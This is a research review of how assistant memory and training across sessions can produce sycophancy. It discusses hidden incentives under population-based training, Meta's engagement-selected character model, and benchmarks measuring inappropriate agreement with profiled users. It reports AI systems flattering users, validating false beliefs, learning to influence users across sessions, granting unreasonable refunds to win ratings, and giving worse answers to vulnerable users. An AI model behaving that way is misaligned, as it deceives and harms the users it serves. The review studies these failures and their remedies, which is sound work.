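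The researchers suspected that an outer loop could reveal such incentives. They mainly used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the software replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Each learner may optimize only for its current step, but selection depends on scores that earlier steps have affected.

The researchers built two tests. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds a whole point to the next step, so constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0. The agent is set to value only the current step, so it should defect. If it often cooperates, it has learned the hidden incentive. In the other test, a system predicts two random numbers whose best guess is always zero. Guessing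 too high for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step.

Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Learners often failed under population-based training, especially with large populations and frequent selection. They also failed in the prisoner's dilemma under a different outer loop, but only when it scored them on more than one step.

Q-learning failed without any outer loop, settling into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The method here kept a running average of the reward for each action. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its current reward often includes the benefit of its previous move, and the average wrongly credits that benefit to the current move. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions; otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

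The same confusion could occur with an assistant. A model that flatters Dana on Monday will probably flatter her on Thursday too. If Monday's flattery made her more receptive, it is partly responsible for Thursday's high rating, but training credits the rating to flattery in general. Comparing several answers to the same prompt should largely prevent this, because Dana is equally receptive to all of them. Thumbs-up data usually covers only one answer per prompt, so it lacks this protection. Krueger and colleagues did not use language models, and no published experiment appears to have tested the effect in an assistant with memory.

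### Choosing the version that users return to

Companies also run an outer loop when they test several versions of a model on users and release the one that does best. In the example, a version that asks about Dana's fears would average 0.8 over the week, and a plain-speaking version would average 0.7. The first version would win a week-long test even if training never credited Monday's question for Thursday's rating.

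If the company also measures how often people come back, later sessions count directly. OpenAI looked at usage patterns when it tested the GPT-4o update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

The best-documented case comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. During reinforcement learning, the model completed a fixed conversation and was rewarded only for its final response. The reward came mainly from a model of annotators' preferences. After launch, Meta compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day test on randomly chosen users, measuring how regularly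 and how much they used the characters.

Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased both how regularly people used the model and how much they used it, by up to 8.8 percent and 19.4 percent respectively. Meta's process combines short-sighted training with selection over a week, the arrangement that Krueger and colleagues warned about. But these results don't show that the model learned to influence people across sessions. The versions also improved in ordinary ways, such as generating images and refusing fewer harmless requests. The reward model received system instructions, a description of the character and the conversation so far, but no separate profile of the user.

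The weekly test also revealed a mistake that the reward model had not detected. The model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, yet people used the characters 2.9 percent less. As with clickbait, measuring over a longer period showed a problem that scoring single responses had encouraged.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides some evidence about what selection on usage might favour. It examined chat logs from people who often had very long and frequent conversations with chatbots, and found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. These messages may not have caused the longer conversations, since people who are already attached to a chatbot might both invite such messages and talk for longer. The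 study also measured the length of conversations rather than whether people return.

Selection between versions is a fairly weak way to teach anything complicated. Eight yes-or-no release decisions carry at most eight bits of information, which is enough to favour a warmer tone if the versions already differ in warmth, but far too little to build a detailed strategy for different kinds of users. Such a strategy would have to come from the training inside the loop.

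Return visits can also influence that training indirectly. Meta chose Love reactions as a reward partly because users who gave them were more likely to come back. After adjusting for other factors, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* found that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of Love reactions on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of being active in days 8 to 14. Training hard on these reactions might weaken that link. The most heavily trained model began saying goodbye too early, which the researchers suspected could please people in the moment but reduce later use. They did not measure whether its users came back less often. They left training on retention itself for future work and noted that such long-term outcomes can be much harder to model.

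### Moving users between models

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of an environment, and the software moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that gives up reward now then makes the next step easier for a competing learner, so selection no longer favours giving up reward.

Swapping reduced bad behaviour in both tests to near-normal levels and stopped the Q-learning failures. But agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when there were only ten learners and selection happened at every step.

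It did not help in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones. Population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further. The interests of the separate user groups diverged, so the best recommendation for one group could be wrong for another.

Swapping is still possible when an assistant has memory. Knowledge of Dana is useful only with Dana, but her notes belong to her account, and the same weights can serve anyone. A company could send her to version A on Monday and version B on Thursday, with the notes available to both. Suppose A asks about people's fears, B answers plainly, and half of users get A first while the other half get B first. A would average (0.7 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.65 and B would average (0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.85. B now has the higher average because it benefits from A's questions.

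This calculation assumes that B can use A's notes as well as A could. If the versions write very different notes, or people get used to one version's manner, users could diverge as they did in the news simulation. Swapping also fails if the company measures whether people return, because Monday's version gets the credit as soon as Dana comes back. Nor does it help if the company trains separate weights for each user, since moving the model would remove the personalisation.

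An ordinary week-long test keeps each user with the same version instead of swapping, so that version can benefit from its own earlier effects.

### Retraining on conversations that memory has shaped

Companies also collect conversations from a released model and use them to train the next one. Users who come back contribute more of these conversations, so a style that brings people back can become more common in the data even if nobody rates it.

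Suppose half of new users meet a model that urges them to rely on it, and 60 percent of them return, compared with 40 percent of the others. Each person who returns has four more conversations in the same style. Users who meet the first style then average 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 conversations and the others average 2.6, so the first style makes up 57 percent of the data. If each new model copied that mix exactly and users behaved the same way each time, the first style's share would reach 79 percent after five rounds.

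Limiting how many conversations each person contributes would remove this effect. Meta's process limited any one character to 3 percent of the conversations and removed very similar prompts. These steps might reduce the effect without eliminating it.

The conversations used to retrain a model can affect how much people use it. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from older versions' conversations. People used the first copy 10.6 percent more. The simplest explanation is that recent conversations reveal the model's current weaknesses. The comparison did not test whether earlier sessions had changed the users.

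Fresh ratings may not correct an influence that has already changed a user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whose preferences have changed may ask for more of the same when the company next collects data. If an early version of the assistant taught Dana to expect reassurance, her new ratings would favour reassurance, and the next version would learn from them. This spread from one version to the next is still a conjecture for assistants with memory.

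### Training across sessions on purpose

Like Jiang and colleagues, other researchers have trained models to write notes by rewarding the later answers that the notes lead to. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a model stores information in some sessions and answers questions in others. Each storing session receives

0.5 × (share of valid tool calls) + (average score of the later answers).

In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of training from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32. Their main problem was that a model's notes from earlier sessions affect its later ones, so comparing two attempts in the tenth session is unfair if they stored different things in the first. The researchers therefore also reran individual sessions several times from the same stored notes and compared the results. The reward was the accuracy of answers that depended on each session, minus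 a penalty for storing too much.

This is strong evidence that training can reward collecting facts for later use. However, the model was rewarded for correct answers, and it could not influence the users because the conversations already existed, as in Jiang and colleagues' work.

Influence is hard to reward when it pays off only after a long delay. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) explains that a note from an early session may matter only when a much later question calls for it, so there is no direct evidence of most notes' value. *MemBuilder* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the memory after every session with questions prepared in advance. The difficulty of rewarding delayed effects offers some protection against unwanted long-term strategies, but researchers have good reasons to overcome it.

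Training can even reward a model's notes as soon as it writes them. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who each had three preferences about how to work with an assistant, such as wanting the key points at the end. After each session, the model wrote notes for the next one, and its reward depended on how fully a judge found that they covered the preferences the user had insisted on. Before this training, adding memory to one small model lowered its success on tasks by 1.03 percent. After training, memory raised success by 3.43 percent.

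So a company can train an assistant to prepare for later sessions without waiting for them, by rewarding notes that a judge rates as likely to be useful. Mehri and colleagues rewarded complete and accurate notes about working preferences. A judge that instead rewarded notes likely to make Dana happy might give higher scores to notes about her sore points.

Recommendation systems come closer to directly rewarding influence on users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines its ideal reward as whether a person returns or stays active within a set time after a recommendation. In practice, it uses a substitute based on what people do after opening the recommended item.

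No published experiment appears to have rewarded an assistant for a user's approval in later sessions while letting its earlier behaviour change that user. It is therefore unknown whether a language model would learn to make people easier to win over across several conversations.

### When the memory contains ratings

An agent can also learn from one session to the next without any change to its weights, if its memory records how people rated its earlier actions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models chose an action that had worked well in the past but harmed the user or the business. In one example, an agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to someone who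 had been shot. Without the memory, none of the models chose such an action.

The researchers also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers suddenly rose. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Telling models to use their memories only for reference reduced the average rate of harmful choices in the 40 cases from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

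The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so these rates don't indicate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The agents were also repeating actions that had already earned good ratings, which is simpler than preparing a user for a later session. Consumer assistants mostly store notes about the user rather than a score for each answer, but a note can also show which answers the user liked. If an assistant notes that Dana was delighted to hear her plan was sound, it could repeat the reassurance on Thursday with no training in between.

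## Do assistants agree more with users they know more about?

Assistants usually agree more with users they know more about, but how much more depends heavily on the model and the test. Researchers measure this by asking a model the same question with and without information about the user. In an experiment with real people's conversations, a stored profile made one model 45 percentage points more likely to tell users they had done nothing wrong, but had little effect on another model. In a larger experiment with invented users, the average increase was 7 points.

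### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues recruited 38 students at American colleges. The students used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual assistant, sending an average of 90 messages each. Each student's messages stayed in one conversation, which averaged about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. In one, a traveller leaves a friend stuck in an airport for 17 hours and goes to a hotel. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed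 with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 percent of a sample of 300.

Each model answered with no context and with three kinds of added text: unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, the student's own conversation, and a memory profile. A language model produced the profile by summarizing the student's personality from the conversation. The last three columns of the table show changes in percentage points, and asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

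| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Unrelated conversations | Student's own conversation | Student's memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |

The paper reports these changes with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Each answer scored 0 or 1, so the regression coefficient of 0.450 for Gemini 2.5 Pro means that its share of sycophantic answers rose by 45 points, from 30 percent to roughly 75 percent. The result for GPT-5.1 is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because its rise with a memory profile was 5.8 points and statistically significant when the researchers analysed all the kinds of context together.

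The amount of information a model had about a student does not seem to explain the pattern. The full conversation contained everything the profile was based on, yet it raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by only 2 points, compared with 33 for the profile. However, the profile came with instructions to pick out the user's key personality traits and use them in the answer, and the conversation did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that instructions to personalise may matter more than the information itself. They did not give a model another student's profile, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. In the two models they checked, a more accurate understanding of a student's personality was not associated with more sycophancy.

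Some models also agreed more when given long conversations that had nothing to do with the student. In MIT's article about the research, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. That cannot be true of every model, since unrelated conversations made GPT-5.1 less sycophantic. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are less reliable than the others because long contexts sometimes made it produce nonsense, and the researchers discarded 38 percent of its student conversations.

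The forum's verdicts are an unreliable standard for some of the ten conflicts. The researchers had ChatGPT shorten the posts, turn romantic partners into friends and remove many personal details. In one rewritten version, the user asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet after work when a friend often has guests over until seven. Many sensible people would say no. It is therefore unclear how many answers were sycophantic, but this doesn't undermine the finding that models answered the same question differently once they had a profile.

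### Mirroring a user's politics

The same students also helped test whether models adopt a user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could implement on topics such as immigration, taxes and abortion, with and without the student's conversation. The student then rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their politics.

On average, having the conversation made no significant difference to how closely a model's explanations matched the student's views. But the match was closer when the model could work out what those views were. Each model described the student's politics, and the student rated the description's accuracy on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with a rise in the match of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one was associated with a rise of about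 0.4 for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

This result is closer to evidence that models use what they know about a particular person, because the effect depended on whether that knowledge was correct. But the behaviour is less clearly a fault, since no single immigration policy is the right one to explain, and picking one the user likes may be ordinary personalisation. It would be harmful if it happened repeatedly and the user never heard a good explanation of a policy they might oppose.

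### A matched profile and someone else's

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested what happens when the profile describes someone else. They wrote 3,298 messages from 953 invented users, designing each message to draw unjustified agreement from a model. The messages contained claims about facts, morals, the user's abilities, the user's own work or the nature of AI. The researchers had labelled in advance how well supported each claim was, so models were not penalized for agreeing when agreement was appropriate. Their automated grader matched human judgments on about 92 percent of nearly 400 examples.

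Fourteen models answered each message with different text before it. A matched profile described in one paragraph the person for whom the researchers had written the message. The long conversations were about 32,000 tokens each.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
| Someone else's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
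| Long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| The same person's conversation | +1.7 |
| Someone else's conversation | +2.2 |
| Matched profile, then long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matched profile, then the same person's conversation | +3.53 |

The models agreed inappropriately about 22 percent of the time on average without any added text, and about 29 percent of the time with a matched profile. The rate rose for all 14 models, but by only 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

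Profiles and conversations seem to work differently. A profile affected agreement only if it matched the person asking, but someone else's conversation raised agreement slightly more than the person's own. Replacing most of the personal conversation with technical text made little difference, and agreement still rose by 2.4 points when only about a tenth of the text was personal. A chatty, personal exchange appears to encourage agreement whether or not it contains information about the user.

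For each message in the mismatched-profile comparison, the researchers chose a profile as different as possible from the intended person in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. If Dana's question about a bakery loan came with notes about a retired plumber, a model might reasonably ignore them. The comparison therefore shows that a profile has to fit the message to have an effect, but not that it has to be true. A stranger's profile that suited Dana's question might have had the same effect as her own.

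The profile also had less influence when a conversation separated it from the message. It added 6.97 points when it came directly before the message, 3.87 when the long technical conversation came between them, and 1.82 when the person's own conversation did. If assistants behave the same way, stored notes would have the most influence on the first question of a new chat, when the model has read little else.

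The way a message was written mattered more than the profile. Even with no profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent of those whose writers seemed very open to it. The messages may also have differed in their claims, but the 20-point gap suggests that users can reveal a lot about the answer they want even when the assistant has no memory of them.

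### Questions selected because models fail them

In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for sycophancy on 200 neutral questions, each accompanied by notes that included a relevant belief or trait of the user. The median model failed on more than 97 percent of the questions. In one example of a bad answer, the assistant recommends mounted animals for a user's lodge because the user believes taxidermy is honourable.

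The researchers found these questions by searching for cases where models failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sets of notes, each with a question, three other models answered, and a judge scored how badly the notes influenced the answers. The search then produced variations on the examples that worked best. The researchers tried the top-ranked ones on more models and had people remove any that seemed unnatural. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate doesn't indicate how often an assistant fails with ordinary questions. The paper describes the sycophancy scenarios as realistic and says they "approximate deployment risk", which is hard to reconcile with how the researchers chose them.

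The scoring also raised the rate. Each model answered every question three times and failed if any of the three answers was bad. GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed on 59 percent of questions by this rule but gave a bad answer only 36 percent of the time on a single attempt. If its failures had been spread evenly and independently over the questions, three attempts would have produced a failure rate of

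1 − 0.64³ = 74 percent.

The lower figure of 59 percent means the model's bad answers were concentrated on certain questions. For most other models, the scoring rule made less difference. Grok 4 failed on 99 percent of questions on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 76 percent.

Two control experiments are more informative than the headline figure because they show that the content of the notes caused most of the failures on the questions tested. In the first, the researchers took 50 questions from each part of the test and replaced each user's notes with notes from another example. Sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100 percent to 6–42 percent, depending on the model. In the second, five models answered all 200 questions without notes and failed about 30 percent of the time. Some of those failures may be false alarms, because the judge could still see the notes and might have mistaken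 answers that happened to match them for deference.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) covers excessive personalisation more broadly. Only 400 of its 1,700 questions, which are based on long dialogues involving 20 speakers, concern sycophancy. Performance fell by 26 to 61 percent when models had memory, but that figure combines sycophancy with bringing up irrelevant personal details and repeating the same details.

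On the questions with false factual claims, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory, where a higher score means less sycophancy. With memory, it scored between 38 and 44, depending on the software that supplied the notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. Scores also fell on questions where the user wanted support in a moral or social dispute.

Half of the sycophancy questions ask about events that never appeared in the user's history, to test whether the model claims to remember them. GPT-4o-mini's score on these questions dropped from 68 without memory to between 22 and 27 with it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model with no memory can reply that it has no record of earlier conversations. Hu and colleagues did not test the models with another user's memories, so their results cannot separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect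 of having memories at all.

A false note can also make a model less accurate even when the user asks a neutral question. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from space, after the assistant has stored a note that the user was taught at school that it is. In a preliminary test with notes like this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent, and the share of its answers that matched the false note rose from 24.3 to 52.3 percent. This may have been sycophancy, but the model could also have mistaken the note for evidence.

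### More warmth does not always mean less honesty

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) examines a model's tone separately from its willingness to disagree. The researchers combined random traits, such as age, education, income and personality, into 500 short descriptions of users. Nine models answered questions with and without a description, and were not told how to use it. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two answers.

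The models became more emotionally validating and more hesitant when they had a description. Their willingness to disagree depended on the situation:

- **Personal advice.** Models challenged the user's view of the problem more often. They used the person's traits to suggest another way of looking at it.
- **Blame in a dispute.** Models were no more or less likely to hold the user responsible, even though the forum had judged all these users to be at fault.
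- **Debate.** Models became more open to the user's position. In longer debates, tested on one model, it gave up its own position significantly more often when its opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience.

Descriptions of the user did not consistently make models more sycophantic on factual multiple-choice questions. When models gave in, it was usually because the user had challenged their answer.

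A profile could make Dana's assistant kinder about how tired she is and also more likely to question her plan. A test that counted every sign of warmth as sycophancy would miss that difference. The finding on blame also contrasts with the large rises that Jain and colleagues found using the same Reddit forum. The two studies used different models and measurements, but they also gave the models different instructions. Jain and colleagues told the models to use the user's personality, while Kelley and Riedl let the models decide whether to use it. The instruction may therefore have caused part of the rise.

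### Less accurate answers for some users

Knowing about a user can also make an answer worse without making it more agreeable. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. A short biography before each question varied the user's education, command of English or country of origin. The researchers looked for questions that a model answered correctly for some users but not for others, and concluded that poorer performance disproportionately affected vulnerable users.

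The models tested are now old, so the experiment is mainly useful as a warning about what to test. A benchmark that measures only praise or agreement would miss this problem. For example, if Dana's assistant inferred from its notes that she had left school early and therefore gave her a worse explanation of interest rates, it could mislead her without flattering her.

### Why the results differ so much

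The studies measured different things, so averaging their results would make little sense.

| Study | Whose information the model had | What counted as a bad answer | How researchers chose the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Real students, summarised by a model | No hint that the user was at fault | Ten disputes in which a forum blamed the user | −6 to +45 points with a memory profile |
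| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Invented people | Failing to question a claim that needed it | Messages written to tempt one invented person | +0.3 to +21.4 points with a matched profile |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Invented people | Deferring to a stored belief in any of three answers | A search for questions that models failed | 59 to 100 percent of questions failed |
| Hu and colleagues | Speakers in a set of long dialogues | Accepting false facts, among other things | Questions written to invite agreement | Scores on false facts down by 27 to 51 points |

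In the Meta experiment, the user states a doubtful claim in every message, so a model can agree with it even without a profile. The profile only adds information about who is making the claim. In PersistBench, the question is neutral and the user's opinion is only in the notes, so a model without notes has no opinion to defer to. PersistBench therefore measures the combined effect of learning what users believe and who they are. Even if both tests had used ordinary questions, this would give PersistBench a larger gap between answers with and without memory than the Meta experiment.

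None of these experiments used the memory feature of a commercial assistant as a customer would. Jain and colleagues explain that companies do not offer those features through the interface researchers use to test models, so they built their own. The choice of memory software matters because *Recalling Too Well* found that memory systems made models more sycophantic than the original chat history did.

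Some models are affected much less than others, so a strong effect is not inevitable. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to profiles that made Gemini 2.5 Pro far more sycophantic, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate in PersistBench. But newer models do not always do better. In the Meta experiment, a matched profile raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of inappropriate agreement from 24.3 to 33.6 percent, a larger increase than average. All the models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026.

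A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. Some Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately in the Meta experiment, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave bad answers to 68.5 and 76 percent of PersistBench questions on a single attempt. They may be better at challenging a claim the user makes openly than at noticing when a stored belief has shaped their answer. PersistBench's search for difficult questions probably also explains part of the gap.

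A model can have a low rate of sycophancy only because it fails to use its notes about the user. PersistBench includes 100 questions that require memory, and GPT-5.2 failed to use it properly on 23 percent of them, compared with 2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all 18 models, however, failure to use helpful memories was only weakly related to sycophancy, so a model doesn't have to ignore what it knows about Dana to be honest with her.

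Reasoning may change the results, but there is little evidence on this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in all 14 models. Pulipaka and colleagues compared versions with and without reasoning in two model families and found no meaningful difference in sycophancy, but all of these versions failed so often that a difference would have been hard to detect.

### Does the extra agreement depend on wanting it?

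Comparisons between different people's notes show that an assistant's agreement can depend on the user. In the Meta experiment, matched profiles produced 6.6 points more inappropriate agreement than mismatched ones with the same messages. This shows that memory affects the assistant's behaviour, but evidence of targeting would also have to show that profiles increase agreement mainly for users who reward it.

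In a related analysis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two language models score each invented person's description for how much that person seemed to want agreement. Someone who "finds disagreement uncomfortable" scored high, and someone who "welcomes being shown wrong" scored low. The researchers then estimated how the effect of a matched profile changed with this score.

Including a profile in the prompt increased agreement slightly more for people who wanted it. On average, the profile multiplied the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 1.58. Each standard deviation in the score for wanting agreement multiplied this effect by a further 1.07, to roughly 1.7 for someone one standard deviation above average, compared with 1.5 for someone one below. Without a profile, people who wanted agreement were slightly less likely than others to get it, so the larger increase left them no more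 likely to get it than anyone else.

The profiles cannot explain that starting difference, since the models had not seen them. It probably reflects differences in the messages the researchers wrote for each person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat the analysis as a reason for further research, not as evidence of how models represent their users. Kelley and Riedl report a clearer sign of selective treatment, with models becoming significantly more open to a user's position when they predicted that the user wanted validation.

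Models agreed most with users who seemed closed to disagreement. They could have learned this from ratings like those in Meta's preference data, or from human writing. The studies tested only finished models, so neither result shows that models learned to do this because it earned good ratings.

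## How memory software can cause agreement without any learned motive

An assistant can agree with a user's mistake even if training never rewarded it for pleasing anyone. Suppose 11 percent is high for a loan like Dana's, but in April she tells the assistant that it is normal. The assistant explains that she could probably find a better rate, but she doesn't accept this. The memory software then stores "Believes 11 percent is a normal rate for a business loan" and leaves out the explanation. When she asks about the loan in May, the model receives her claim without the objection. It might treat the claim as fact and tell her that the rate is reasonable. That answer would be sycophantic, but the way Dana rates answers would not have caused it.

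The main evidence for this explanation comes from *Recalling Too Well*. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and they tested memory systems made by other companies. Writer therefore has a commercial interest in how businesses see these products. But the paper includes its prompts and many of the stored notes, so readers can check part of its reasoning.

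### False beliefs from an earlier conversation

The researchers started with 398 multiple-choice questions about science and medicine and 200 about moral choices. For each question, a language model invented a plausible false belief that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then generated a conversation in which a user held that belief and an assistant kindly corrected it. In one conversation, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant repeatedly explains that it pairs with thymine. Most human annotators found 90 percent of a sample of the science conversations and 76 percent of the moral ones at least partly realistic, compared with 94 percent of real conversations.

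The model under test answered each question with no context, with the full conversation, or with notes that one of three memory systems had extracted from the conversation. The researchers measured

sycophancy = P(y = y* | y₀ = ŷ).

Here y₀ is the model's answer without context, ŷ is the correct answer, y is the model's answer when given the conversation or notes, and y* is the wrong answer that the user's belief supports. The measure therefore counts only questions the model gets right on its own. Without context, GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly, so a rate of 41 percent means it switched to the user's side on about 78 of those 190.

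| Model and questions | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, science | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.2, moral | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, science | 3.0% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, moral | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |

Three other models also became much more sycophantic on moral questions. One of them, Kimi K2.5, reached 69.8 percent with Mem0. Memory made no meaningful difference on a set of mathematics questions, which GPT-5.2 nearly always got right. The researchers suggest that sycophancy is worst when a question is ambiguous and the model is less confident.

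The moral questions probably exaggerate the problem. Each describes a named person's dilemma and then asks what "the user" should do. In one, Jenny thinks her baby may need a clean nappy, and Mem0's note describes the user as a busy mother who thinks a change can wait if the baby isn't upset. A note like that nearly answers a question about what the user should do. Some of the supposedly wrong answers are also defensible, such as running away from a school bully instead of standing up to him. The science questions are a cleaner test, and the increases on them were small.

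### What the notes leave out

To find out which step causes the problem, the researchers gave models either the notes or the full conversation and varied the prompt around it. One prompt listed the text under the heading "Available memories", while a minimal prompt added very little. These were the sycophancy rates on moral questions:

| | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
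| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with extracted notes raised sycophancy by 15.1 points with the minimal prompt and 9.8 with the memory prompt. Switching from the minimal prompt to the memory prompt raised it by 8.8 points with the conversation and 3.5 with the notes. Extraction therefore did more harm than the wording of the prompt. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) states that returning to the full conversation roughly halves sycophancy when the prompt stays the same. That is about right for the minimal prompt, but with the memory prompt the reduction is closer to a third.

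The notes are not harmful just because they are short. When the researchers replaced them with summaries of different lengths, sycophancy showed no clear trend with length. On average, the summaries produced 57 percent as much sycophancy as the notes did on moral questions, and 45 percent as much on science questions.

Mem0's notes seem to leave out almost everything the assistant said. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions was 43.7 percent when the assistant had agreed with the user's false belief and 42.1 percent when it had firmly disagreed. With the full conversation, the assistant's disagreement reduced the rate from 15.5 to 5.3 percent. With Zep, which keeps some of what the assistant says, the rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent.

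But most of the gap between Mem0 and the full conversation must have a cause other than lost corrections. When the assistant agreed with the user, there was no correction to lose, yet Mem0's rate was still 28 points higher, compared with 37 points higher when the assistant disagreed.

Extraction may contribute to the gap by making claims sound more certain. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that Mem0 and another memory product, LangMem, rewrote casual, hedged remarks as flat statements in a small set of constructed cases, and that models generally relied more on the flat versions. If Dana says "I think 11 percent is probably normal", a note might drop both "I think" and "probably". However, many of Mem0's notes in Writer's test kept the words "User believes", so false certainty is unlikely to explain the whole gap either. Some of it may come from the match between those words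 and a question about what the user should do.

The notes record a user's change of mind much better. When the user admitted the mistake in the conversation with the firm assistant, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. Kwon also found that memory products updated a claim if the correction came in the same session, but kept the old claim if the facts changed later and nobody mentioned the change in a conversation the software processed.

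Accurate notes can correct a model's mistakes. When the user was right and the assistant agreed, Mem0's notes led GPT-5.2 to correct its answers to 87 percent of the moral questions and 38 percent of the science questions it had got wrong on its own. The moral figure is based on only about ten questions, because GPT-5.2 made few mistakes without help.

These results fit the idea that models use notes as evidence, but a model trained to please could produce the same results. It would agree with a user who was right and drop a claim that the user had withdrawn. The effect of the assistant's disagreement is more informative, because the user usually still held the false belief in those conversations. A model trained only to please would have little reason to answer differently in those conversations, yet GPT-5.2 did so with the full conversation and with Zep's notes.

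### Three ways to repair the notes

The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0, the system with the highest rates overall. They also used 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations to check that the assistant could still remember useful things.

| | Sycophancy, moral | Sycophancy, science | Accuracy on memory questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
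| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The warning told the model that its notes might contain opinions or misconceptions. It was the only remedy that made the model slightly worse at remembering. Xiang and colleagues found a larger drop when they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. Its performance on questions that called for personalisation fell by 13 to 21 percent.

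To include the assistant's side, the researchers relabelled its messages as the user's before giving them to Mem0. This worked, but it produced muddled notes. According to one, the user thought John should break up with Lisa by text but also believed that people should break up in person. The researchers recommend storing both opinions under the right names. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a similar system, which records where each memory came from and whether the model may treat it as fact. It outperformed earlier systems on two tests of long-term memory but required more computation.

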